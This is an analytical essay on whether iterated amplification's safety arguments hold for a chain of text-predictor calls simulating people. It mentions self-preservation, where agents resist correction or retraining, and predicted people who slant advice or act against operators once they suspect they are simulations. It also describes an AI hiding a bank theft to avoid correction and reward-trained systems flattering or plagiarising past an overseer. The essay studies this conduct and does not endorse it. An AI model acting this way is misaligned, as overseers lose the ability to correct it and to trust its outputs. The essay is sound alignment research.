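# Whether iterated amplification's safety arguments hold for chains of predicted humans

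## Trained models and predicted people as steps in a tree of answers

Iterated amplification (IDA), which Paul Christiano developed in the second half of the 2010s, is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no single person could demonstrate or judge. Developers can train a system to play Go because a program can check who won, and to label photographs because people can label them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points to tasks where neither kind of training signal is available, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. If developers instead train the system on something measurable, such as how satisfied users say they are, it may end up manipulating users. Under IDA, a person breaks the hard question into easier ones, passes these to copies of the current AI system, and combines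 the replies. The combined answer becomes a training example for the next version of the system.

A different design keeps this division of labour but uses one text-predicting model instead of a succession of models. The model predicts what a person would write at each step, and these predictions are then combined. Much of the case for IDA's safety depends on the real person at its centre. A chain of predicted humans has only estimates of such a person, so each premise of the safety arguments for IDA needs checking before anyone relies on those arguments for the chain.

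### The ideal tree

Both designs approximate the same ideal, which Christiano named HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Imagine a person at a desk with a question and a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as that same person would, if she sat at the same desk with the same machine. To consult it is therefore to consult a copy of oneself, who can consult further copies in turn. If H(q, M) stands for the answer that the person gives to question q when she can consult M, then HCH is whatever satisfies

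HCH(q) = H(q, HCH).

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes this as in effect "a massive tree of humans". Each node takes a question and any sub-answers and returns an answer, and the nodes at the bottom answer without help. Nobody could staff such a tree, because with three subquestions per node and ten levels below the top it already needs 88,573 people, and the ideal version has no bottom level.

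How much such a tree could achieve depends on how far questions can be broken into simpler ones. Ought, a non-profit that Christiano worked with, used the name "Factored Cognition Hypothesis" for the hope that arbitrarily complex tasks can be broken down this way, if perhaps very slowly. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Christiano treated search as the easy case, because if one person can recognise a good answer, enough people can find one by trying candidates. Facts about the world are harder. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower just by splitting up the question; somebody has to go and look. Hubinger adds that trees of people might fail to reproduce intuitive flashes of insight.

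### How IDA trains towards the tree

IDA approaches HCH in rounds. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) gives the procedure in pseudocode, which starts with an untrained model A and repeats the step A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is the human overseer. In Amplify, H answers questions with the help of many calls to A. Distill then trains a new model that gives the same answers quickly and on its own. This model becomes the assistant in the next round.

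In the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, an agent, X, starts out answering at random. When a question Q arrives, H poses a subquestion and X answers it. After a fixed number k of these exchanges, H writes a final answer A, and the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A) is recorded. To save human time, a second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict both the subquestions H chooses and H's final answer. H′ then replaces H and, with copies of X answering its subquestions, generates many question-and-answer pairs. X learns from those pairs to give the final answer directly. These processes run in parallel, and H has to keep supplying new transcripts because X's answers to the subquestions change as it improves.

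So IDA already uses prediction of a person to save labour. The chain of predicted humans leaves out X.

In the early rounds X's replies are noise, and H answers what she can unaided. X learns those simple answers, which helps H answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. A commenter on Cotra's post calculated that if the first model is useless and H consults two copies per question, the model of round n imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. According to Hubinger, the process would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

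In every round, the person, H, chooses the subquestions and decides what to make of the replies, and models replace only H's assistants. Some readers misread Cotra's statement that the amplified system "takes over the role of H as the overseer" to mean that models gradually replace H too.

Training does not preserve the tree. Christiano and colleagues expected the finished agent to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H while working in its own way, possibly by heuristics that treat a problem as a whole. They tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks, including finding distances in a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program standing in for H. X learned almost as fast as a comparison model trained on correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of solved examples. These results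 are decent evidence that a model can learn stably from a target that keeps changing, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments provided no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

That gap is still a reason to doubt the whole approach. A post from March 2026, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, dismisses IDA's algorithms as unlikely to work very well, but tries to rescue Christiano's broader idea of an AI that does only what its supervisors would approve of. Its complaint is that IDA would be too weak to matter, not that it would be dangerous. A chain of predicted humans probably faces the same complaint, because it also depends on people's ability to split and recombine questions.

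### Predictors, and what one can condition on

A predictor is a model that has learned to estimate what text or other observation is likely to come next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes thinking of large language models as predictors and getting useful work out of them by carefully choosing what they predict. It uses the word "camera" for the route by which information gets from the world into the training data. A language model's camera is indirect. People write online about things that happen, and software collects the pages, filters them and splits them into tokens, the small units of text that the model processes.

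The user steers a predictor by giving it a condition, which is a set of observations to start from. The predictor infers what state of the world most likely produced those observations, and then what further observations would follow. Its predictions depend heavily on its background knowledge. Suppose the condition shows Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might predict that he is returning home to his family. One with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might predict an earthquake instead. This is a way of thinking about predictors rather than a claim about their inner workings, as Hubinger and colleagues told a reader who found the picture too strong.

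A condition can contain only observations, not facts. In the standard example, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. A user can ask what happens next given that the camera shows the diamond, but not given that the diamond is there, because a thief could have taken it and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the camera would show the same image.

This restriction is severe for a chain of predicted humans. A developer who wants a careful pharmacologist's answer can only supply text that such an answer would plausibly follow, such as a letterhead, a date, a case file and some earlier correspondence. The same text might also precede a parody or another AI system's answer. Hubinger and colleagues gave an OpenAI model of the time the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it produced an essay explaining that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical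 Report" in front of the title, naming a research group in the field, the model produced a report that announced a full solution. The added words made such a report more likely without making its solution real.

### Building the tree out of calls to one predictor

Given a predictor P, an ordinary program can imitate the tree. It first conditions P on a question and on whatever text establishes who is answering. If the predicted person writes an answer, that node is finished. If she writes subquestions, the program opens a fresh call for each of them. When the replies come back, it adds them to the original condition and calls P again for the final answer. In the notation used above, with C for the chain,

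C(q) = P's prediction of what H would write, given q and access to C.

The recursion is the same as in HCH, except that a prediction of H replaces H. In practice, the program needs a depth limit, beyond which the predicted person must answer unaided. P's weights stay fixed throughout.

In the chain, P makes many small guesses, each about what a person might plausibly do in an hour at a desk. Asking P in a single call what HCH would say would instead require one very large guess about the output of a tree that nobody has seen.

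### What can sit at a node

A real person, a trained policy, or a prediction of a person could answer each question in the tree. A real person uses her own judgement, and her lapses and loyalties can affect her answers. A trained policy answers as it does because training adjusted its weights until its answers matched an overseer's or satisfied the overseer. A prediction of a person is P's estimate of what would appear in the text, and it depends on both the condition and what P has learned about people.

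A policy's safety depends partly on whether training rewards it for matching the overseer or for satisfying the overseer. A page on Arbital, an online reference site, distinguishes imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, from approval-directed agents, which take the action the user would most approve of. IDA can use either kind. Christiano and colleagues trained X to reproduce answers, but expected that many important applications would instead train it to maximise a reward learned from the amplified overseer. Training doesn't reward an imitator for writing something the overseer would not have written, but it rewards an approval-directed system for anything that raises its score, including flattery. The commenter who worked out the 2ⁿ − 1 figure considered IDA safe when trained by imitation and unsafe when trained by reward.

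An imitation learner and a predictor are harder to tell apart, since both learn by matching data. (X in the 2018 experiments was a model that predicted the amplified overseer's output.) An imitation learner reproduces the behaviour of a particular source, whereas a predictor models a whole stream of text, with people among its causes. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect a pure imitation learner to generalise beyond the ability of the people it imitates. In their view, a predictor can produce work that nobody in its training data could have produced, because some conditions make it likely that someone capable of that work exists. It still cannot exceed what any conceivable human could do.

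IDA can exceed the limits of its overseer only through amplification. A chain of predicted humans can do so either with a larger tree or with a condition that implies a more capable person. The second method adds a risk, because a predictor that can infer an expert it has never seen can also infer an author nobody wanted.

### One question through both designs

A sensible physician who was asked "Should this hospital switch to a new blood thinner?" would split the question into whether the drug prevents more clots than the present one without causing more bleeding, whether it interacts badly with what the hospital's patients already take, and how much it costs. Answering each part requires facts that further splitting can't supply, such as trial results, prescription records and the manufacturer's price. These have to come from documents or from what the model learned in training.

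Under IDA, most of the work happens in training, before the hospital asks anything. A physician, or the model that predicts her decisions, receives questions like the hospital's and asks the current X the three subquestions. Early in training, X's replies are useless and she relies on her own knowledge. Once they are good, she weighs them and writes a recommendation, which X learns to produce directly from the original question. In the version that trains X by reward, she would use X's help to score candidate recommendations, and the next X would learn to produce recommendations that score well. The training questions have to cover drug interactions and prices as well as whole purchasing decisions, or X will be of little help to her. When the hospital asks its question, X answers at once without a physician, and it may reach the answer in a way that looks nothing like splitting the question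 into three.

With the predictor, everything happens after the hospital asks its question. The program conditions P on the question and the hospital's papers, and the predicted physician writes the three subquestions. The program then makes three new calls, each of which can have its own condition: a trial statistician with the published results, a pharmacist with the prescription records, and an accountant with the price list. Suppose they reply that the drug prevents more strokes with no more bleeding, that it reacts badly with an antifungal some patients take, and that fewer blood tests offset its higher price. The program adds these replies to the physician's condition, and in the last call the predicted physician recommends switching, except for patients on the antifungal. This takes five calls in total, or seventeen if each subquestion splits into three more.

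The second design has no later generations of models and no overseer who supplies target answers or scores while a model learns. P was trained, but on a prediction task and before anyone built the chain. Under IDA, the real person's decisions shape the model in every round, whereas the chain draws only on what people have written in the past and on whoever reads the result. The chain also keeps the tree, which IDA discards. The hospital has to run the whole tree for every question, but a sceptical pharmacist can open the reply on interactions and check it against the records.

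The split stays the same, and the result still depends on somebody's skill in splitting questions and weighing answers. The hope behind HCH, as Hubinger describes it, also carries over, at least in outline: in a tree composed entirely of humans, all the optimisation comes from the humans, which should make it possible to keep the tree safe. In the chain, this holds only to the extent that each prediction really is a prediction of a human.

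### Four arguments, and what it takes for one to transfer

Four arguments make up much of the safety case for IDA. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) proposed a basin of corrigibility, in which a system roughly disposed to help its overseers stay informed and correct mistakes will tend to become more so, and small errors will shrink. The second argument relies on ascription universality. A question-answering system has this property for computations of a given size if an informed observer would trust its stated beliefs over any beliefs that can reasonably be ascribed to such a computation. An overseer with this property would have no blind spots for the overseen model to exploit. The reliability argument is that redundant calls and cross-checks can make the whole tree fail less often than its parts, even over very many steps. The argument from myopic training is that a model has no reason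 to steer later outputs or the world if it chooses each output only for that output's own score, such as its closeness to what HCH would say.

An argument transfers to the chain of predicted humans if its conclusion still follows there. Either each premise must remain true when predictions replace the trained models, or something else in the chain must support the conclusion in place of the premise that failed. The general conditions that Cotra lists for IDA illustrate this. IDA requires some people who, with enough assistants, memory and time, could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. The chain requires such people too, and P must predict them well. Both require an amplification step that introduces no misaligned optimisation, though the assistants in the chain are predictions. IDA also requires distillation to preserve alignment, so that the new model behaves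 as H would have behaved. The chain has no distillation, but the purpose of this condition still applies, because whatever answers at a node must act as the person would have acted. In the chain, only the accuracy of the predictions can ensure that.

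## The basin of corrigibility when no successor is trained

Christiano's basin argument depends on a succession of models more than the other three arguments do, so it is a natural place to look for premises that fail in the chain. In *Corrigibility*, he uses "corrigibility" broadly, and switching off on request is only a small part of it. He claims that developers don't need to make a system perfectly corrigible, because one that is close will help them make it more so.

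### Four premises

The argument starts from an agent that serves its overseer's short-term preferences. One of her preferences is to be able to correct the agent, so when she presses the off button, it turns off because she wants it to. Most other goals give an agent a reason to resist correction, since it will usually get less of what it wants after somebody retrains it to want something else. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that many partly learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further updates.

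A rough grasp of the overseer's preferences also has to be enough. Christiano thinks it is, at least if we set aside how reliable the agent's predictions are outside its training data. An agent can predict that people object to lies without a deep theory of human values. If it is considering a plan because the plan would deceive the overseer, it can easily predict that she would object, and doing so is probably easier than coming up with the plan. Christiano contrasts this with an agent that cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, where a slight difference in values makes the two adversaries.

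The argument for the basin depends on a premise about which successors an agent prefers to build. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has inherited a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion on. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it can infer that she would want the approximation improved. Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

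Finally, errors must not push the system out of the basin. Christiano grants that some small changes to a mind would do this, and sees the task as designing agents whose likely successors stay in it.

A system that nobody retrains could still serve its overseer's short-term preferences with only a rough understanding of them, but it could not build better successors. The premise about large errors requires a sequence of steps, and either calls in a chain or generations of models would meet that requirement.

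### Drift inside a team

Christiano separately claims that under amplification, a team made up of the overseer and her assistants may come to act on slightly different values from those of its members. He expects the team to notice and manage this drift unless it is already large enough to destroy corrigibility. His case for IDA needs this claim for an induction. If each amplified team stays corrigible and each new model copies its team faithfully, corrigibility survives any number of rounds. This claim is also the part of his argument closest to a chain of predicted humans, since the drift happens inside one tree.

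A team of corrigible agents is not necessarily corrigible. Christiano made this point in the comments on a critical post by Wei Dai (2018), *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*: "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." Suppose a helpful agent asks an assistant for the fastest way to make the user some toast. The assistant optimises for speed, and no agent in that branch of the tree considers whether the user could still interrupt. Christiano would have the agent ask for the fastest way that also keeps the user in control, or for each method along with its drawbacks. For the same reason, he distrusts the question "What behavior is best according to values {V}?" An agent answering it treats a guess about the user's values as settled, so it has no reason to go back and ask her.

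The wording of the subquestions matters, not just the character of whoever answers them. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* likewise argues that in IDA the way of splitting up a task must itself be corrigible. A chain needs predicted people who can split tasks this way, and very few real people have ever practised it.

### A predictor with fixed weights

The predictor, P, only estimates what someone would write and doesn't serve anyone's preferences itself. The predicted person serves whoever the condition implies she works for. She will probably try to help a hospital if she is writing under its letterhead, but may try to help a drug company if the case file reads like the work of the company's consultant. She is never loyal to the developers who run the program, because nothing in her situation mentions them.

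P has the rough grasp that the premise requires, but that grasp needn't guide its output. A model trained on a large part of what people have written can surely predict that a hospital would object to a misleading reply about drug interactions. An approval-directed agent uses that knowledge to choose its actions, but P can have the same knowledge and still predict a misleading reply if the condition suggests an author who would write one. Developers can use the knowledge by adding a call to P that predicts what the hospital's chief pharmacist would say about a draft, and having the program discard the drafts she is predicted to reject.

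P has no successor to improve. It also doesn't drift, because the weights that answer on Friday are the weights that answered on Monday. Whether that is good news depends on how good the weights were to begin with. If P's pharmacists tend to play down rare interactions, they will do so in every call, and no later generation will put it right. IDA has both the danger of drift between generations and the chance of repair. In the chain, correction has to come from predicted people who check one another's work on a question, or from designers who revise the conditions between questions. (Retraining P on the chain's own answers would bring succession back, with problems of its own.)

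The formal definition of corrigibility in Nayebi (2025), *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, requires any sub-agents or successors an agent builds to respect shutdown commands. The chain meets this condition automatically, because only the program can open a call and nothing is left running when the developers halt it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would call this correctable rather than corrigible. In Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion with the researcher Jeremy Gillen, Harms pointed out that GPT-5 doesn't stop anyone from changing its weights because it can't. Predicted people are correctable for the same reason, since they can influence the world only through what they write. They can still mislead whoever reads it.

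### Whether a predicted person would defer

An accurate prediction of a person has that person's attitude to correction, and people are not corrigible in Christiano's sense. In the debate, the closest human example Harms could offer was a good personal assistant, who brings her employer the decisions that are his to make and tells him facts he may have missed. Harms added that even a great assistant is not perfectly corrigible. A real pharmacist has a career, political opinions and perhaps a grudge against a manufacturer. She helps her hospital partly because its aims overlap with hers, and Christiano thought that kind of arrangement would break down as soon as the aims diverged.

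This seems too pessimistic about ordinary employees. Many people disagree with their employers about long-term matters and still report honestly, out of habit, professional pride or fear of dismissal. But Harms also observed that a subordinate gets harder to control as her power grows relative to her employer's. A single predicted pharmacist has little power, but a large tree of predicted people answering questions that the hospital cannot check could have a great deal.

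Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, gives an example of how easily a subordinate can influence a decision. An ageing billionaire who is dividing his estate among his grandnephews asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't get through them all, so the valet can change the will just by choosing which albums go on top. A corrigible valet would bring a representative selection, or first ask what the decision should depend on. Each node in a chain makes a similar choice when it selects which findings to report to the node above. In Armstrong's harder case, the billionaire has only vague ideas about what makes a good charity and wants the valet to educate him. Any lesson will shape what the billionaire values, and Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility requires working out human values first.

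Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that the motive is what counts. Steering the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs is fine if the valet does it because the billionaire is frugal, but manipulative if the valet does it merely to make the job easier. This reply helps the chain somewhat, because people leave plenty of written evidence about their motives and a condition can include it. A developer who supplies years of a pharmacist's candid correspondence has better grounds to expect candour than one who supplies a job title. Even so, the developer can expect only ordinary human good faith, which is familiar but unreliable under temptation.

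### People who notice that they are predicted

A predicted person might also stop cooperating because she works out that she is a prediction. No prediction reproduces a working life exactly, so a predicted pharmacist might notice that the case file has no third page, or that her colleagues all write with her own turns of phrase. With a text predictor, "noticing" need only mean that the predicted text begins to reflect the discovery.

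A predicted person's belief that she is simulated is harmless in itself. Some real people believe the same about themselves and still do their jobs. The belief becomes a problem when she has evidence that the real person would lack, because she may then act on it in ways the real person never would. She might refuse to answer, write to the operators, or slant her advice to get something from them. In terms of the basin argument, the operators would then be overseers she never agreed to serve.

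An implausible situation can make a predicted person suspicious even when every detail is consistent. For example, an executive whose interviewer asks only for decisions about one company's current problems may well start to wonder who is using the answers. People in the chain are prone to this kind of suspicion because they receive narrow questions with little explanation. But each call starts with no memory of earlier ones, so a person has less chance to become suspicious in an hour than they would over a month of remembered calls.

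Researchers who favour using predictors in this way consider the problem minor. P determines everything a predicted person perceives, so it might predict people who don't notice inconsistencies. But people who overlook every inconsistency are poor predictions of people, and nobody knows how P would resolve this conflict. The practical remedy is to use conditions that could plausibly arise in real life, which is easier when developers write the conditions out than when reward training introduces them by accident. A developer could also base the predictions on a volunteer who agreed beforehand to take part, so that she would discover nothing she hadn't already accepted.

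### How errors accumulate

A toy model shows what the basin contributes. The numbers are invented, and the model is only an illustration. Let e(k) be the gap, after k steps, between what the overseer wants and what the system does. Each step keeps a fraction r of the error it receives and adds a fresh error d:

e(k+1) = r·e(k) + d.

With d = 0.1 and no error at the start, the gap grows as follows.

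| r | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | no limit |

Whenever r is between 0 and 1, the gap settles at d/(1 − r). In effect, Christiano argues that corrigible systems have an r below 1 and that the gap settles inside the basin. If the edge of the basin lies at 1.5, a system with r = 1 crosses it after fifteen steps. A single error of 2 would immediately put any of the three systems outside the basin, where r is not guaranteed to stay below 1.

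In IDA, k counts generations of models, but in the chain it counts the handoffs within one question. In a tree with ten levels below the top, any one line of reasoning passes through ten handoffs on the way down and ten on the way back up. Without correction, the gap along that line therefore reaches 2.0, even though the tree has tens of thousands of nodes, and it starts again from zero on the next question. The gap has no such limit in a long sequence of calls where each person continues the last one's notes. The chain also can't lower d by itself, because the same P adds the same kind of error at every step, whereas better assistants could in principle lower d from one generation of IDA to the next.

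Nayebi proves a related result for agents that spawn further agents. If each agent's learned parts have small enough error and its planning is close to optimal, the chance of violating any of the safety criteria stays bounded over a discounted horizon, where later steps count for less. The discount keeps the sum of many small errors finite, as an r below 1 does in the toy model. However, Nayebi's agents are designed around a small set of explicit safety values, while a predicted pharmacist has only the values that pharmacists have.

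### What could pull a chain back

The easiest correction is to repeat the original question, and the reason for asking it, in every call. Each predicted person then compares her task with what the hospital asked instead of with her neighbour's paraphrase. If "Is this drug safe with our patients' other medicines?" has become "Does this drug interact with anything?", the next person can see the difference. Records from outside the chain help in the same way with matters of fact, because a pharmacist who has the prescriptions doesn't have to rely on a summary of them.

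A further call can ask a second predicted person whether a reply answers the question. If she removes half of the error that reaches her, r is 0.5. But she comes from the same P, so she is better placed to catch slips than a bias that all of P's pharmacists share. The designers' revisions matter more against a shared bias. The designers lower d by changing the conditions between questions, which is the closest thing the chain has to Christiano's improving successors.

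None of these corrections comes from a tendency in P. In Christiano's argument, the agent itself wants to be closer to what the overseer wants, so it should tend to correct even errors that nobody foresaw. The designers of a chain have to think of each kind of correction in advance, with one partial exception. A conscientious person who receives a strange question will often ask what it is for, and if the program lets her send it back up the tree, she provides some correction that the designers didn't plan. Christiano's claim that a team manages its own drift holds to that extent, provided that P predicts conscientious people.

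### Disputes over the basin

All this assumes that the basin exists for trained agents, which some researchers deny. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, sees the basin as another name for ordinary trial-and-error engineering. He expects this process to fix quickly every fault that tests can reveal and then stop making progress, with the main problems still unsolved. He compares it to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The tests will reveal leaks and drag, but to predict what a storm does to the hull after ten years of rust, the builders need a theory of how the sea differs from the lake. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run large research projects, helped to redesign itself and thought hard about its own aims. Machine learning makes the problem worse, in Gillen's view, because developers can train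 away any bad behaviour they notice without learning whether they removed its cause.

The shifts that Gillen fears most involve a system that keeps learning and improving itself. P does neither, so much of his argument doesn't apply to a chain. But the designers of a chain still use the same test-and-patch loop. If they add a line to the condition saying that the pharmacist pays scrupulous attention to rare interactions, the omissions may disappear from the answers to their test questions, but the designers won't know whether the pharmacist is now more careful or only sounds careful. A large tree is also meant to answer questions that nobody can check, so there is the same gap between testing and use as in the example of the lake and the ocean.

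Large trees also put people in unfamiliar situations. Gillen drew his examples of hidden flaws from human psychology. One is a habit that keeps a person's behaviour acceptable until she examines the habit and finds that she doesn't endorse it. A tree that combines thousands of hours of predicted reflection might lead to many such discoveries. In the comments, Gillen said that humans obviously lack corrigibility and are just as susceptible to such shifts.

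One commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle ground in which an AI reports problems as it runs into them. Gillen accepted that there could be, but expected most changes of mind to happen too quickly for that. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to drop habits they no longer endorse, and that those who lose their religion tend to lose it in stages. If so, this is mildly encouraging for the chain, because its changes of mind would be human ones and every handoff leaves text that someone can read. Another commenter argued that a capable, nearly aligned AI would take over more and more of the correcting itself, so correction need not stop. That argument doesn't apply to a fixed predictor, which doesn't initiate corrections to itself.

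Harms, the basin's most persistent defender, argued in *0. CAST* (2024) that corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that an AI wouldn't protect from modification, so an almost-corrigible AI should assist the people who modify it. Unlike Christiano, he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training on people's short-term preferences, and he wants developers to make it the AI's only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Harms present the basin as a hypothesis. They propose training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be corrigible, and checking whether corrigibility remains stable as the models become more capable.

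Later in 2025, after conversations with Gillen, Harms conceded that the picture of a basin makes the plan seem less brittle than it is. Two designs can be similarly corrigible but so different as programs that no series of small changes leads from one to the other. He still regards corrigibility as the least bad target for companies that insist on building very powerful AI. The conditions given to P are brittle in the same way. Adding a few words can change which author P predicts, and the designers have no guarantee that a small edit to the text will change the author's behaviour only slightly. The chain does have the advantage that an honest predictor would have no incentive to keep its own weights unchanged.

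Wei Dai questions whether a system could learn corrigibility at all. A translator who sees only a few words at a time can't use much of her skill, because it is tacit and works only on whole sentences. Wei Dai thinks that being helpful while leaving the user in control is a similar skill. IDA may have to split tasks into small pieces to protect the overseer from harmful inputs, and an overseer who sees only small pieces will be too literal and lack judgement about what the user wants. Christiano treated many of the resulting mistakes as incompetence. In his view, an AI that makes money for its user by secretly hacking a bank, not realising that she would object, has failed badly but is still inside the basin. It would be incorrigible if it hid the theft to avoid her correction.

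P learned from whole documents, so the tacit skill should be available to a chain whenever a call shows the predicted person the whole case. The skill is lost again if she sees only a fragment. This gives developers a reason to use fewer, larger steps, although each predicted person then sees more material that might mislead her.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai raised a different difficulty by asking which version of the user a corrigible AI should defer to once it has changed her mind. If it defers to the user as she was at the start, nothing in the AI corrects her after an honest but biased argument has persuaded her of something false. If it defers to the user as she is now, the basin moves with her, and the AI can shift it by influencing her. Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the AI to influence her values only in ways she would want, and regarded the remaining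 risk of moral error as a separate, less urgent problem. Wei Dai feared that small misjudgements about what she would want could compound.

Here, unlike in IDA, the program can call P any number of times to predict the same person as she was before she read any of the arguments. If a long line of reasoning ends in a surprising recommendation, the program can use a new call to check whether her earlier self accepts the reasoning. This supplies some of the pull towards the original user that Wei Dai found missing, though if the two selves disagree, the earlier one may be wrong.

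Steven Byrnes recommends a similar arrangement for a very different kind of system. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he tries to save approval-direction without IDA by having the agent judge each plan by the overseer's present approval. If the agent brainwashed her, she would approve afterwards, but the plan appals her now, so the agent drops it. Byrnes gives human pride as a working example. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise but won't trick him into giving it, because thinking of the trick makes Alex imagine Hugh's disgust at it. If real people work this way, at least some predicted people should too, and a chain can make the check explicit by asking P for the overseer's verdict on each proposal.

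Byrnes took two difficulties from the researcher Abram Demski, and both apply to the chain. The imagined overseer may differ from the real one, and an overseer can't judge proposals she doesn't understand. A commenter added that imagined approval has no feedback loop to correct it when it departs from what is good. Byrnes offered no solution and said he didn't yet know whether the idea leads to a safe design. A hospital can at least show its real chief pharmacist a sample of the same proposals and check whether P's version of her gave the same verdicts, though this helps only with proposals the real pharmacist can understand.

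## Ascription universality and what the predictor knows but the chain does not say

A reviewer can reject a proposal as dangerous only if she recognises the danger. If a drug regimen is harmful for a reason that no pharmacist has discovered, the hospital's chief pharmacist will approve it, and an accurate model of her will predict that approval. The same ignorance is more dangerous under IDA, because the AI system that the overseer is rewarding may have discovered the reason. Ascription universality is Christiano's attempt to say how well informed an overseer must be to rule this out. He defined it in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), and chose an awkward name partly to show that the definition was preliminary.

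### Beliefs stated and beliefs ascribed

The definition compares a question-answering system, A, with another computation, C. (In Christiano's notation, C stands for any computation, not the chain, and X stands for a quantity, not an agent.) One finds out what A believes by asking it. If A answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, it believes that there probably are. This method would fail for a system that understood only Spanish, or one that lied, but Christiano needs it only for A, which developers intend to consult anyway.

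C may not answer questions at all, so he allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, an observer can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it values a pawn. She can also look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If it outputs 1 for a large number, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime.

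Christiano never defines "reasonable" exactly, but his guide is that an ascription mustn't depend on difficult reasoning that the system didn't do. A program that answers yes to everything will answer yes about Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody should credit it with believing the theorem. One commenter objected that outputs alone can't settle what an imperfectly rational system believes, so the interpreter ends up prescribing its beliefs. The definition doesn't require anyone to decide which reasonable ascription is right, because A has to do better than all of them.

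### Dominance

The obvious meaning of "better informed" is "more accurate about everything", but no system could achieve that. Even someone who learns a true fact will move some of her other estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore asks which of two sets of beliefs a particular observer would trust. The first set, E₁, dominates the second, E₂, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

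for every bounded quantity X and every suitable Φ. E is the observer's own expectation, meaning her best estimate given what she knows. One can picture E₁ and E₂ as endless tables that list an estimate for every quantity, so E₁[X] is the entry for X in the first table. X might be the number of patients harmed out of a thousand, or a variable that equals 1 if some statement is true and 0 if it is false. The upright bar means "given". Φ is a piece of information about the two tables, such as "the first lists 0.1 for X and the second lists 0.6". It must be simple to define, and a finite number of approximate entries must be enough to establish it, which helps to keep out self-referential paradoxes.

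The left side is her estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is her estimate, also after learning Φ, of what the first table lists for X. If the two are always equal, she adopts the first table's entry regardless of what she learns about the second table. For example, if she learns that the first table lists 0.1 for X and the second lists 0.6, her estimate is 0.1.

This is a lot of trust, and the observer must also prefer E₁ to her own opinion, so E₁ has to include everything she knows. A commenter pointed out that she could make this fail by thinking of a random number that E₁ doesn't include. Christiano accepted the requirement. He gave the example of a debate judged by Alice, which can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. In the hospital, a safety officer who saw a patient bleed yesterday knows a fact that the chain lacks until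 somebody adds it to a condition.

Dominance depends on how beliefs came about as well as on what they are. If two computations list identical estimates, one after careful work and the other because a programmer typed in a lucky guess, the observer could sensibly trust only the first.

### A family of answerers

No fixed A can dominate every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated than A. Christiano therefore uses a family, A[C], with one answerer for each computation C, ideally only slightly more powerful than C. The family is ascription universal for a given observer if, for every C, A[C] dominates every reasonable ascription of beliefs to C.

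In the idealized version, the answerer A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so all computations of the same complexity have the same answerer, which never looks inside them. The candidates rely on perfect search. In one, a tree of people finds the most useful possible piece of advice about a question and then uses it to answer. Christiano hoped to show that such a tree with a budget of kn, for some constant k, dominates a tree with a budget of n and no advice.

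In the practical version, A[C] can also use C as a hint. If C consists of training a neural network and then using it, the people in the tree might consult individual training examples and use interpretability tools, which are meant to make a network's internal workings understandable. Christiano thought that none of his practical candidates was plausibly universal without further mechanisms, and he didn't expect any of them to succeed unless its idealized counterpart did.

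### Why an overseer needs it

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem that universality would solve. An overseer can find it hard to oversee a reward-maximising agent even when she controls the reward and is smarter than the agent. Suppose the agent is asked to write an original novel and copies long passages from an obscure book. Even if the overseer is a much better critic than the agent, she may not have read that book, in which case she rewards the plagiarism.

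Dominance would prevent this. Let U(a) measure how good action a really is, and let the overseer, whose beliefs are E₁, give each action the reward E₁[U(a)]. Assume the agent always takes the action with the higher reward. If it chooses a₁ over a₂, the overseer's estimate of U(a₁) is higher than her estimate of U(a₂).

Let X = U(a₁) − U(a₂) in the dominance formula, and let Φ be the statement that the overseer prefers a₁, together with anything the observer has learned about the agent's beliefs, E₂. The right side of the formula is positive, so the left side must be too. The observer should therefore also expect a₁ to be the better action, even after learning what the agent knows. Without dominance, this step fails, and an observer who learned that the agent had information about the copied passages would no longer share the overseer's estimate.

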